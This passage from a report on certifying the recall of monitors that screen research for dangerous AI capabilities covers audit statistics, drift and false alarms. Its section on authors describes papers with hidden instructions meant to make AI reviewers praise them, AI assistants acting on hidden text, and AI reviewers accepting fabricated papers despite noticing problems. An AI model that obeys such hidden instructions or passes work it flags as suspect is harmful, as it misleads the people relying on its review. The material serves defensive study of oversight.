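Suppose experts read a random sample of the corpus and find 14 signals, 12 of which the monitor had flagged. The operator studies the two misses, adds a sentence about each to the prompt, and runs the monitor again. It now flags all 14, the score needed to claim 80% recall. That score is evidence for the claim only because a monitor with 80% recall would rarely flag all 14 by luck. An operator who has seen the answers can get any monitor to flag all 14, and its recall on all the other signals may not have changed.

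Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prevent this by requiring the operator to finalize both the monitor and the audit procedure before looking at any audit labels. Until then, the operator can use other labelled documents to improve the prompt as often as they like. Once the operator has seen the audit labels, they can use them to design the next version but not to certify it. Learning only whether the monitor passed or failed also counts as seeing the labels, because an operator who changes the monitor after a failure is responding to them.

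Picking the best of several prompts also breaks the rule. If ten prompts each have 80% recall and their misses are independent, there is a 36% chance that at least one will flag all 14 signals in the sample. The operator can allow for this by fixing the ten prompts in advance and allowing each a 0.5% chance of error instead of 5%. A prompt then has to flag 24 signals out of 24, which means reading about 24,000 documents at a prevalence of 0.1%, instead of 14,000.

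If the candidates are different score thresholds for the same model, the operator doesn't have to divide the allowed error among the tests. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's method starts at the lowest threshold, which flags the most documents, and raises it in steps fixed beforehand until a test fails. The operator keeps the last threshold that passed. That threshold can be too high only if the first one that misses too much falsely passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

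Drawing a fresh sample after each change avoids reusing labels, but an operator who keeps drawing samples until the monitor passes will eventually see it pass by luck. Clinical trials address this problem by setting an error budget for the whole series of tests. For example, the operator could assign half of a 5% error budget to the first test, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on. To show 80% recall, the monitor would have to flag all 17 signals in the first test, all 20 in the second, all 23 in the third and all 26 in the fourth. However long the series lasts, the chance of ever certifying a monitor with 80% recall or less stays below 5%.

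The same bias can arise within a single test. An operator might check the results after 14, 22 and 30 signals and stop at the first pass. To pass these checks, the monitor must have caught at least 14, 21 and 28 signals, respectively. A monitor with 80% recall has less than a 5% chance of passing any particular check, but an 8.6% chance of passing at least one of the three.

Statisticians have developed bounds that remain valid whenever the operator stops. One way to construct such a test is as a series of bets against the claim that recall is only 80%. The operator starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.125 for each sampled signal that the monitor flagged, and halves it for each one that the monitor missed. If recall is exactly 80%, the score doesn't change on average, because

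$$0.8 \times 1.125 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 1.$$

A score with this property has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The operator can therefore check the score after every signal and claim a recall above 80% as soon as it reaches 20.

With this freedom, the monitor needs 26 flagged signals in a row to pass instead of 14, and each miss adds about six more. But a miss no longer means failure, and a monitor with 90% recall will eventually pass if the signals don't run out. It would need a little over 80 signals on average, or more than 80,000 readings at a prevalence of 0.1%. The operator would have to spread these over many quarters without changing the monitor.

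That may not be possible if the monitor depends on a commercial model. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested the then-current version of Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, in September 2026. Pangram retired that version on September 30, after the tests had finished. The measured error rates were still correct for that version, but the company had replaced it.

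When a supplier replaces the model inside a monitor, the operator needs a new certificate even if the prompt stays the same. For the corpus that experts have already audited, however, the operator can get one without any more expert reading. The new model runs on the old corpus, and the operator counts how many of the known signals it fails to flag. If the audit showed that the old monitor missed at most $U$ signals, and the new one drops $d$ of the signals that the old one found, then

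$$\text{signals missed by the new monitor} \le U + d.$$

Suppose the old monitor found 80 signals and the audit put an upper bound of 20 on the number it missed. If the new model misses five of those 80, it has missed at most 25 of at most 100 signals, so its recall on that corpus is at least 75%. This doesn't break the separation rule, because the audit bounded the number of signals in the old unflagged pool, which doesn't depend on the new model. The operator can carry over the old certificate in the same way to a prompt improved by studying the audit labels, but can't use those labels to certify a higher recall.

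The calculation doesn't cover documents that arrive after the change. An operator can avoid unplanned changes by running an open-weight model, which no supplier can withdraw, though it may be weaker than the best commercial models.

### When research changes

A monitor's recall can fall even if the monitor stays the same, because the documents change. No study appears to have measured this for a monitor of dangerous capabilities. The closest evidence comes from Nakajima and Mizuno, who measured how well software for detecting AI-written text works on text from new language models.

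The researchers took 4,000 abstracts published in a scientific journal between 2009 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed, and had 23 language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite them. They then trained detectors to tell the rewrites from the originals, and set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of human-written abstracts. When tested on rewrites by the same model whose rewrites they were trained on, the detectors caught a median of 99.9%.

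A new model's text arrives before anyone can train a detector on it. Nakajima and Mizuno simulated this by training detectors only on the same company's earlier models. For 18 of 20 new models, the detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites. But they caught only 26.6% of GPT-5's rewrites and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, although they had caught more than 99% of the rewrites by Meta's previous model.

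A detector's age was a poor guide to its performance. A detector trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and its successors, while one trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of those by the much later Qwen3.8. Vocabulary was a better guide, since the more two models' word frequencies differed, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other. Detection collapsed twice, at the two largest shifts in vocabulary between a model and its predecessors.

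Updating the detectors brought problems of its own, as the results for Muse-Glimmer show.

| Detector | Muse-Glimmer rewrites caught | Human abstracts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Meta's earlier models | 3.8% | about 1% |
| Trained on Muse-Glimmer | 97.4% | about 1% |
| 23 detectors, one for each model | 98.6% | 11.9% |
| One detector trained on all 23 models | 66.2% | 0.8% |
| Pangram | 20.2% | 0.02% |

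Detectors trained on OpenAI's three newest models also caught almost none of the rewrites by GPT-4, so updating a detector to catch newer models' text can leave it unable to catch older models' text. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts but missed four out of five rewrites by Muse-Glimmer. An operator who tracked only a monitor's precision could similarly overlook a large drop in recall.

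The analogy with hazard monitoring is loose. These detectors were small models that learned statistical patterns of style from examples, whereas a language model following written instructions can recognise a familiar hazard described in unfamiliar words. A new language model also changes the style of everything it writes at once, while research usually changes paper by paper. Nakajima and Mizuno studied only one journal and one way of rewriting abstracts. The keyword filter is the part of a monitor most like their detectors. If a new technique has a name that isn't on the filter's list, the filter may drop every paper about it.

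A fall in recall on one kind of hazard can be hard to see in the total. Suppose the monitor finds 80% of the familiar kinds of signal but only 10% of a new kind, and the new kind grows to a fifth of all signals. Overall recall is then

$$0.8 \times 80\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 66\%.$$

The decline may look modest even though the monitor misses nine out of ten signals of the new kind. A sample of 14 signals would include about three of the new kind, so experts should record what kind of hazard each missed signal describes.

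Word frequencies can provide an early warning without expert labels. An operator could compare the word frequencies in each quarter's papers with those from the quarter experts last audited, and arrange a new audit when the difference is large. But 100 signals in 100,000 documents hardly affect the overall frequencies, so the comparison is more likely to reveal a shift in a whole field than the first few papers on a new hazard.

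Small, regular samples would quickly reveal a general collapse in recall. If experts read 2,000 random documents a month, they would find two signals on average. In months when they find exactly two, a monitor with 80% recall would miss both 4% of the time, compared with 92% for a monitor whose recall had fallen to 4%. Two misses should trigger a full audit. A monitor that still had 80% recall would sometimes miss both if tested every month, so two misses would not prove a collapse.

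New hazards can also fall outside the written definition of a signal. Recall doesn't drop when this happens, because documents that the definition excludes don't count as misses. If a definition covers only AI systems that help people work with listed pathogens, a monitor can have 100% recall without flagging a single paper on designing new pathogens. Experts who read an audit sample could mark any document that worries them, even if it doesn't meet the definition. This would take very little extra time.

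If the operator then broadens the definition of a signal, the old audit labels no longer show which documents contain one. Experts who found no signals in 13,000 documents would have to review those documents again, unless they had recorded enough about each one to apply the new definition.

### When authors respond

Some authors already hide instructions for AI systems in their papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) describes 18 papers, found on arXiv in July 2025, that contained instructions visible to software but not to human readers. The instructions were meant to make any AI system used in peer review praise the paper or recommend accepting it. Lin found no such papers on four other preprint servers. He describes the 18 as a lower bound, because authors could have hidden instructions in the version they sent to reviewers and removed them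 before posting the paper.

Later reports describe the practice outside arXiv too. *PhantomLint* (2025) reports that the organisers of ICML, a leading AI conference, found similar instructions in papers they had accepted in 2025. It also found them in theses, a book chapter and job applicants' CVs. ICLR, another major conference, now treats hidden instructions as research misconduct, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026). In August 2026, Techdirt reported that a person acting as their own lawyer had been caught hiding such instructions in legal filings.

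Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reports that the publisher Taylor & Francis confirmed in November 2026 that it had retracted a journal paper over hidden instructions. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a preprint with a hidden instruction that the journal version lacked. A monitor that collects only one version of a paper can therefore miss something that appears only in the other.

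AI systems still sometimes act on hidden text. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz with five visible problems and a hidden sixth. Both noticed something odd about the document and solved the sixth problem anyway. But Lin found that hidden instructions had no effect when he explicitly asked a model for criticism. This is mildly encouraging because monitors are given a specific question about hazards rather than asked for a general opinion, though Lin's test was informal.

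None of these authors is known to have been hiding a hazard. They wanted good reviews, and someone who wanted to keep a dangerous result secret could choose not to publish it. But if being flagged led to delays, inquiries or lost funding, authors who believed their work was harmless would have a reason to keep a monitor from noticing it. Lin recommends comparing the text that software extracts from a document with the text visible on the page. A monitor could do this for every paper and send a person any that contain hidden instructions.

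Authors can also influence AI reviewers without hidden text. In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent wrote papers about experiments that never took place. Three OpenAI models reviewed the papers and, with a passing score set to match a real AI conference's acceptance rate, accepted between 32% and 67%, depending on how the agent had embellished them. With a slightly lower passing score, they accepted up to 82%.

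The reviewers often noticed problems and accepted the papers anyway. When one of the models, o3, raised a concern about a paper's integrity, it still gave the paper a passing score 26% to 52% of the time. Jiang and colleagues then gave the reviewers a mixture of real and invented papers and told them to check explicitly for fabrication. The share of papers that drew at least one concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%. When the models only had to say whether a paper was fabricated, they were right 45% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

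Jiang and colleagues used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. They also tested whether AI reviewers can recognise false claims, while a monitor has to recognise dangerous ones. Invented results are more likely to cause false alarms in a monitor than misses. But the gap between the reviewers' comments and their scores matters for monitors too, because a hazard might come up in a model's reasoning even though the paper gets a low score. An operator can guard against this by flagging any paper where a hazard comes up in the reasoning, whatever the score.

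### What an audit can still count

Random sampling can detect deliberate concealment as well as accidental misses. An author can write a paper so that the monitor overlooks it, but cannot control whether it is sampled for audit. If it is sampled and an expert recognises the hazard, the paper counts as a miss.

The recall that audits measure depends on whether experts recognise hazards that researchers have hidden from the monitor. Suppose a monitor would have found 80 of 100 hazards, but researchers manage to hide 30 of those 80 from it. Its recall falls from 80% to 50%. If experts recognise all the hidden hazards, audits will show 50% on average. If they recognise half, the apparent recall is 50 out of 85, or 59%, and if they recognise none, it is 50 out of 70, or 71%.

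Experts who have only the paper may recognise few hidden hazards. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes a test in which auditors looked for hidden flaws in the methods of AI-generated research. They were right 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript, and 81.5% of the time when they also had records of how the AI system had done the work. The test set was balanced, so guessing would have been right about half the time. The test covered flaws rather than hazards, but auditors of a monitor should probably also ask for code and experimental records when a paper seems incomplete.

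Expert readers can also miss problems that are visible in the text. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) studied 100 citations to nonexistent sources in 53 papers that the AI conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Reviewers do not usually look up every citation, so this is weak evidence of how well they would spot a hazard they were looking for. But it does show that having several expert readers does not protect against a problem that none of them checks for.

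Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari extend one of their guarantees to cover experts who miss some signals. If experts have at least a known minimum chance of recognising any signal they read, the operator can divide the limit on missed signals by that minimum. With a minimum of 50%, a limit of 20 misses becomes 40. If the 80 signals already found are genuine, guaranteed recall falls from 80% to 67%. The minimum must hold for every signal, including the best-hidden ones. If experts have no chance of recognising some of them, the audit cannot put an upper limit on how many of those exist.

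Even a perfect audit measures recall only on papers that already exist. Authors may change how they write once they know that a monitor exists or what it looks for, so high recall last year doesn't imply that the monitor still works as well. Unlike ordinary drift, these changes would be concentrated on the kinds of writing the monitor handles worst. An operator who expects authors to adapt should keep sampling new papers and rely less on old results.

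### When the evidence never enters the corpus

Everything so far concerns documents that the monitor collected. Suppose a monitor found 80 of the 100 signals in its corpus, but another 50 exist elsewhere. It has then found 80 of 150, or 53%. Auditing the corpus can't reveal this, because experts would give the same verdicts on its documents however many signals exist elsewhere.

The operator can list some of the missing documents, such as the 165 papers that Epoch AI did not buy. It can add these papers to the unflagged pool and have experts read a random sample. If 5,000 papers are behind paywalls, and experts buy and read a random 300 and find no signals, the operator can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 50 of the 5,000 contain one. The same approach works for untranslated papers if the operator can find experts who read the language. But many Chinese journals are missing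 even from the Georgetown center's corpus, and an operator cannot sample papers that aren't in any catalogue it uses.

Private code is harder to deal with, because a paper may describe a system in general terms while the code that makes it dangerous stays on a company's servers. The corpus will include the paper, but experts will not be able to judge what the system can do. They could label such a paper "cannot tell" instead of "harmless", so that the operator can report how many verdicts depended on missing material.

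A monitor cannot sample unpublished research. Lin points out that many conferences keep papers hidden from the public during review, and much laboratory work never becomes a paper. AI companies also test their strongest models before releasing them. When OpenAI warned in August that Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks, it had not yet released the model, so outsiders could not examine it.

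That announcement is direct evidence about only one company and one model, so it doesn't show how far unreleased models are usually ahead of public ones. But it is enough to show that a monitor of papers, code and released weights can have perfect recall and still not detect a dangerous capability until the developer discloses it. OpenAI chose to publish its assessment, but if a developer stays silent, experts reading public documents can't tell how many such capabilities the monitor has missed.

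## How many false alarms and how much delay can a monitor afford?

A monitor's false alarms must be few enough for its experts to read carefully while a warning is still useful. Flagging every document gives 100% recall, but the experts then have to read the whole corpus, so the monitor saves them no work. When the monitor flags fewer documents, each additional signal still takes more expert hours to find than the one before, and a longer queue delays warnings.

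### Why most alarms are false

In the 100,000-document corpus, the monitor wrongly flags 1,920 of the 99,900 harmless documents, or 1.9%. Even at this low rate, 24 of every 25 alarms are false, because the corpus holds 999 harmless documents for each signal. If an expert needs 15 minutes to judge a flagged document, reviewing the 2,000 alarms takes 500 hours a quarter, roughly one person's full-time work. That is a little over six hours of review for each signal found.

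Precision depends on prevalence $p$, recall $r$ and the share $f$ of harmless documents that the monitor flags:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}.$$

If prevalence falls tenfold, the corpus contains ten signals and the monitor finds eight. It still flags about 1,920 harmless documents, so the total workload hardly changes, but experts now read 241 alarms and spend 60 hours for each signal found. To get back to one real alarm in 25, the operator would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1.9% to about 0.19% without reducing recall.

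Disease surveillance has the same problem. *Assessing 3 Outbreak Detection Algorithms in an Electronic Syndromic Surveillance System* reports average results for a site in Peru where the software caught the only outbreak and had a false alarm rate of 2.6%, but only one alarm in five was real. In *Evaluation of National Event-Based Surveillance, Nigeria, 2016–2018*, Beebeejaun, Elston and colleagues (2021) counted 43,631 raw reports over ten months, mostly from software that searched the internet for disease names. Staff passed 138 of them to senior officers, and their logs contain 63 verified events, or one for every 693 reports.

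### Choosing how much to flag

An operator can find more signals by lowering the score at which the monitor flags a document. The table shows how false alarms might increase as a result. The first and last rows follow from the example, and the middle two are invented but plausible.

| Documents flagged | Signals among them | Expert hours per quarter | Extra hours per extra signal |
|---|---|---|---|
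| 2,000 | 80 | 500 | |
| 5,000 | 90 | 1,250 | 75 |
| 10,000 | 95 | 2,500 | 250 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 25,000 | 4,500 |

Germany's public health institute measured a trade-off of this kind over two weeks in which its staff reported 20 international health threats (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026, *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*). Their usual 56 online sources produced 1,138 articles and captured 15 of the threats on the day of screening. A wider set of more than 1,000 sources captured 16, and captured threats half a day sooner at the median, but it produced 35,546 articles.

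Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari state the choice formally. The operator fixes a list of possible thresholds before the audit, then picks the one that flags the fewest documents while keeping the certified number of misses under a target:

$$\text{minimise } B(t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(t) \le M.$$

Here $B(t)$ is the number of documents flagged at threshold $t$, $U(t)$ is the upper confidence bound on the number of signals missed, and $M$ is the largest acceptable number of misses. The operator can count $B(t)$ without experts, but estimating $U(t)$ requires experts to read documents from the unflagged pool. The bounds must hold for all thresholds at once, because otherwise the operator could pick a threshold whose bound is low by luck.

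Suppose the target is at most 20 misses. The monitor that flags 2,000 documents meets it exactly, but an audit sample large enough to prove this has only a 6% chance of being clean. The chance rises to about 24% if the monitor flags 5,000 documents and about 49% if it flags 10,000. An operator will therefore often need to flag many more documents to certify that the monitor meets the target than to meet it.

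The operator also has to decide whether to limit the number of signals missed or the share missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari leave this choice to the application. Limiting the number makes sense if every miss could be a disaster, but the limit becomes meaningless when signals are scarcer than expected. If the corpus held only ten signals, a monitor that flagged nothing would still meet a limit of 20 misses.

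An operator often has a fixed number of expert hours and wants to find as many signals as possible with them. *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance* (Jackson, Baer and colleagues, 2007) made a similar comparison of six methods of detecting outbreaks, setting each to an alarm rate of 1% and measuring how many simulated outbreaks it detected. An operator with 250 expert hours a quarter could compare prompts by counting the known signals among the 1,000 documents that score highest under each prompt.

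Flagging more than experts can read doesn't help. If they have 300 hours for the 2,000 alarms and take them in random order, they will read 1,200 and reach about 48 of the 80 signals. Recall then falls from 80% for the model alone to about 48% for the monitor as a whole.

### What many alarms do to readers

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they have time to look at everything. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones into a hospital's routine screening over nine months, so that only about 1% of the cases radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

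The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment, so prevalence may not explain the whole difference. But a laboratory experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* varied prevalence directly and found the same pattern. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

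This effect could cancel much of the benefit of flagging more documents. Suppose experts dismiss 22% of the signals when 4% of flagged documents are signals, and 30% when 1% are, roughly in line with the laboratory figures. They would confirm about 62 signals from the 2,000-document pool and 67 from the 10,000-document pool. The larger pool contains 15 more signals, but experts would confirm only four or five more, after an extra 2,000 hours of reading. The true loss could be much smaller, because judging a paper for 15 minutes is very different from searching an image. It could also be larger in an elusion test, where only one document in several thousand is a signal.

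It is hard to stop people from missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that improved detection was mixing in bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also increased false alarms. An operator could try starting each reading session with a batch of known signals and harmless papers, followed by the answers.

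Long sessions seem to matter less. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed screening of more than a million women by 360 experts in England. The experts detected cancer just as well after 200 cases without a break as at the start, and the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. They chose their own breaks and typically spent 36 seconds on a case, so the result doesn't show that someone could read technical papers all day without missing more.

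Repeated alarms are a more obvious problem. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined how 112 clinicians responded to reminders from a medical records system. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. The study was observational, and ignoring a reminder is sometimes correct, but avoiding repeats takes little effort. Nigeria's software collected 69,722 reports in 20 months, which Beebeejaun and colleagues could group by disease, place and date into about 4,571 clusters. An operator could likewise combine alarms about a preprint, its revisions, the journal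 version and the code into one.

Higher precision doesn't necessarily reduce the workload either. Experts can dismiss a silly alarm in a minute, but a plausible one may take them days. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received so many worthless AI-written security reports that they ended their reward scheme in early 2026. The quality of reports then recovered, and Stenberg (2026), who leads the project, wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15–16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, about four times the example monitor's precision. But reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, and in a May post quoted by Willison (2026) in *26th May 2026*, Stenberg described unprecedented pressure from long, detailed and credible reports.

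### When harmless work gets flagged

The 1,920 false alarms, which amount to more than 7,600 papers a year, also involve researchers. If an expert clears a paper within 15 minutes and nobody else learns of the alarm, its authors are not harmed. They are harmed when an operator contacts their employer, delays publication or shares the list of flagged papers. No study appears to have measured how often this happens or how much it harms them.

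In medical screening, false alarms can outnumber misses. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues estimate that radiologists in Europe, Australasia and North America miss 90,000 breast cancers a year, while up to seven million women have unnecessary further tests. Those tests cause anxiety and use resources. A researcher wrongly flagged by a monitor could also suffer lasting damage to their reputation, even after being cleared.

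False alarms are unlikely to be spread evenly across fields. Suppose 5,000 of the harmless papers are about pathogens and all the false alarms are among them. The monitor then flags 38% of harmless pathogen papers, though its overall false alarm rate is still 1.9%. Many of the flagged papers will be by researchers working on vaccines or disease surveillance, whose help the operator may need.

Experts' mistakes matter most to researchers whose harmless papers the model flags. If experts wrongly confirm 0.5% of the false alarms, about ten harmless papers a quarter will be recorded as signals of dangerous capabilities. An operator should therefore keep the model's flags confidential, have a second expert check every confirmed signal, and let authors respond before anyone takes action against them. In an emergency, the operator can warn people who can limit the harm without waiting for that response.

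### Recall with a deadline

A signal that experts confirm six months after its release counts towards recall but may be useless as a warning. Recall within $d$ days corrects for this:

$$R_d = \frac{\text{signals confirmed within } d \text{ days of release}}{\text{all signals in the corpus}}.$$

The calculation should leave out documents released fewer than $d$ days ago, because the monitor may still find them in time. If experts confirm 20 of the 100 signals within 30 days, 60 within 90 days and 80 within 180 days, recall is 20%, 60% or 80%, depending on the deadline. In the German evaluation, the wider set of sources captured 16 of the 20 threats (80%) on the day of screening and 19 (95%) eventually. Both recall figures may be too high, because they leave out any threats the staff never reported.

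Delay builds up at each step. Suppose a catalogue takes a week to index a new paper, the monitor collects papers once a month (an average wait of 15 days), classification takes a day, and flagged papers wait three weeks for an expert. The average delay is 7 + 15 + 1 + 21 = 44 days. Collecting papers weekly would save more than 11 days without any more expert reading. Signals found by an audit can take much longer. If experts sample the unflagged pool at the end of each quarter, a paper from the first week will be almost three months old before anyone can select it.

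Expert review is the step most likely to fall behind. If experts can read 2,000 alarms a quarter and 2,200 arrive, the backlog grows by 200 a quarter, and after two and a half years a new alarm waits three months. The U.S. National Vulnerability Database, which adds details to public reports of software flaws, developed such a backlog. Its staff processed nearly 42,000 reports in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026), but submissions had risen by 263% since 2020. In April 2026, NIST (2026), the agency that runs the database, announced that it couldn't clear the backlog and would move reports from before March 2026 to a category called "Not Scheduled".

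NIST had always prioritised flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. A monitor's operator could similarly review the highest-scoring documents first, but documents whose warning signs the model only partly detects would then wait longest. Delays may also grow when warnings matter most. In Nigeria, reports usually reached senior officers within a day, but the longest delay came at the peak of a Lassa fever outbreak.

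The deadline for confirming a signal should depend on how quickly the capability spreads and how long a response takes. *Who Does Withholding Delay? (2026)* reports that leading open-weight systems perform about as well in cybersecurity as closed systems released four to seven months earlier. If defenders need two months to prepare and similar open weights appear after four months, experts have at most two months to confirm the signal. According to the paper, matching a benchmark score is not the same as carrying out an attack, so the real deadline could be later. If the model itself is released with open weights, anyone can copy it on the first day, and even a quick warning can only help people prepare.

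Operators can test recall within a deadline using the same random samples they use for ordinary recall, but they count a signal as found only if experts confirmed it by the deadline. The monitor has to record the date of every step, and operators must not count confirmations that the audit prompted.

### Underestimating danger and noticing it late

Late detection can be a problem even if the eventual estimate of danger is accurate. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) distinguishes late detection from bias in a theoretical model of tests on AI systems. In the model, danger rises by one point per time step on a scale from 0 to 10, and evaluators estimate it by the highest level that any test has detected. *Bias* is the gap between this estimate and the true level. *Lag* is the time between an AI system crossing a danger threshold, here 5,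 and a test detecting this. The model assumes no false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but not too high.

If tests detect danger at a constant rate $k$, the chance that they have not yet detected the crossing when danger reaches $y$ is

$$e^{-k(y-5)}.$$

With a rate of 2, the average lag is half a time step. With a rate of 0.5, it is about 1.5 steps, and there is an 8% chance that no test detects the crossing before danger reaches 10. Bova and colleagues then suppose that evaluators have few tests for danger above level 6, so the rate drops to 0.1 there. The tests that had a rate of 0.5 now have about a 40% chance of missing the crossing. But their average lag falls to 1.27 steps, because the average leaves out missed crossings, including most of those that would have been detected late.

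A monitor's operator could make the same mistake by reporting the average delay only for signals the monitor found. If the monitor stops finding the difficult signals that used to take months, the average delay falls. Recall within a deadline avoids this problem because missed signals stay in the denominator.

Bias and lag also need different remedies. A monitor that promptly finds minor hazards but overlooks severe ones will lead governments to underestimate what AI systems can do, and hiring more people to clear its queue won't correct that. A monitor with a long backlog may eventually give an accurate estimate, which is good enough for an annual review but not for an emergency. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing resources between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers. An operator could likewise check recall separately for severe hazards, using planted signals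 if real ones are too rare.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations (2026)* explains that outside evaluators with little time before a release can test only superficially, while giving them longer may delay the release. Experts reading a flagged paper face a similar choice between speed and thoroughness, but they can issue a provisional warning before they finish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* points out that precautionary measures can begin before anyone fully understands the problem.

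Even a prompt alarm fails if people dismiss it. Bova and colleagues list this as a barrier to effective testing, noting that evaluators on a tight deadline may treat early warnings as false positives and then look for reasons to justify this. When 24 of every 25 alarms are false, dismissing one is usually correct, so a wrong dismissal attracts little attention. A second expert who reread some of the dismissed documents every week, instead of waiting for the quarterly audit, could find some of these mistakes while the warning was still useful.

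## Which error guarantees could a monitor credibly give?

A monitor's operator could credibly guarantee that the monitor missed no more than a stated number of signals in a named corpus and period. If experts have also confirmed the signals it found, the operator can use that limit to guarantee a minimum recall. Both guarantees come from a method that is wrong at most 5% of the time, and both assume that experts recognise signals when they read them.

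No monitor of AI research appears to have published such a guarantee, but most of the parts needed for one already exist. The bounds come from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, and the blind reading of every pool from Grossman and Cormack. Much of the advice on auditors comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside checks on leading AI companies. The ranking of claims, the reading budget and the model certificate below are new and untested.

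### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

In the table, experts read all 2,000 flagged documents in the 100,000-document corpus and confirmed 80 signals, 12 of them severe. They also read a random sample of 3,000 of the 98,000 unflagged documents and found no signals.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What the operator could publish |
|---|---|---|
| A record of the search | Logs of sources, dates, filters, model versions and failures | "We collected 100,000 documents from the listed sources, and experts read the 2,000 that the monitor flagged." |
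| Recall on a published test set | Known signals sent through every stage, and an account of how the operator chose them | "The monitor flagged 95 of 100 older papers that name a well-known pathogen. It may do worse on other signals." |
| A limit on missed signals | Blind expert reading of a random sample of everything unflagged | "We are 95% confident that the monitor missed no more than 96 signals in the documents we collected." |
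| A minimum recall across all stages | The same sample, and a second expert's check of every signal found | "We are 95% confident that the monitor found at least 45% of the signals in the documents we collected." |
| A minimum recall for severe signals | The same evidence, and a rule for severity fixed beforehand | "We are 95% confident that the monitor found at least 11% of the severe signals in the documents we collected." |

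Outsiders need a record of the search to judge every other claim, though the record doesn't give an error rate. It could show them that a preprint server was left out of the search, or that the software failed to open thousands of files. Epoch AI already publishes its search terms, its prompts and the number of papers it could not obtain.

A test set shows how the monitor performs on known cases. Grossman and Cormack compare this to choosing a surgical procedure that has worked for similar patients, where the patient must still be tested after the operation. Published test papers also become less useful over time, because developers may train new models on them. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding marker text to test sets so that evaluators can detect such training. An operator could also keep a second test set private and report the results on both.

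The limit on missed signals is less informative than a minimum recall, because 96 misses could be many or few depending on how many signals the monitor found. But experts' false alarms cannot make the limit too low, since wrongly marking harmless unflagged papers as signals raises it. False alarms among flagged papers do increase the apparent recall. If ten of the 80 confirmed signals were actually harmless, the minimum recall would be 42% instead of 45%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore extend their limit on misses to readers who make mistakes, but they require further assumptions or adjudicated labels before doing the same for recall.

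The guarantee for severe signals is so low because the sample can't rule out that all 96 possible misses are severe, so the 12 severe signals found could be only 12 out of 108. To show 80% recall for severe signals, experts would have to read about 51,700 unflagged documents, more than half the pool, without finding a severe one. Governments would probably want this guarantee most, but few operators could afford to pay for that much expert reading.

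### Claims that no sample supports

No sample can show that a dangerous capability does not exist. The sample of 3,000 unflagged documents contained no missed signals, but the full set of 98,000 could still contain 96. Even reading all of them would cover only what the monitor collected.

An operator also cannot claim to cover unpublished work. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited insight into the models biotech and pharmaceutical companies develop for their own use, and reading more public papers would not change that.

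An operator also cannot promise that next year's recall will match this year's, because the monitor, the research and the researchers' behaviour may all change. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

Grossman and Cormack go further and write that there is no such thing as a guarantee of having found 95% of relevant documents. They are right if a guarantee means certainty. The guarantees here are weaker, since they depend on the experts' verdicts and the method can fail one time in 20. If 20 operators each published such a guarantee, on average at most one would be wrong.

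### A reading budget

The table gives the number of unflagged documents that experts would have to read without finding a signal. The hours assume that each document takes between three minutes, which was the lawyers' speed, and 15 minutes, the time allowed earlier for a flagged paper. The last column gives the chance that experts would find no signal in that sample if the monitor's true recall is exactly 80%.

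| Recall of at least | Clean readings | Expert hours | Chance of a clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% for one quarter | 3,000 | 150–750 | 54% |
| 80% for one quarter | 13,000 | 650–3,250 | 6% |
| 80% for a year | 14,200 | 710–3,550 | 5% |
| 80% for severe signals in one quarter | 51,700 | 2,585–12,925 | 11% |

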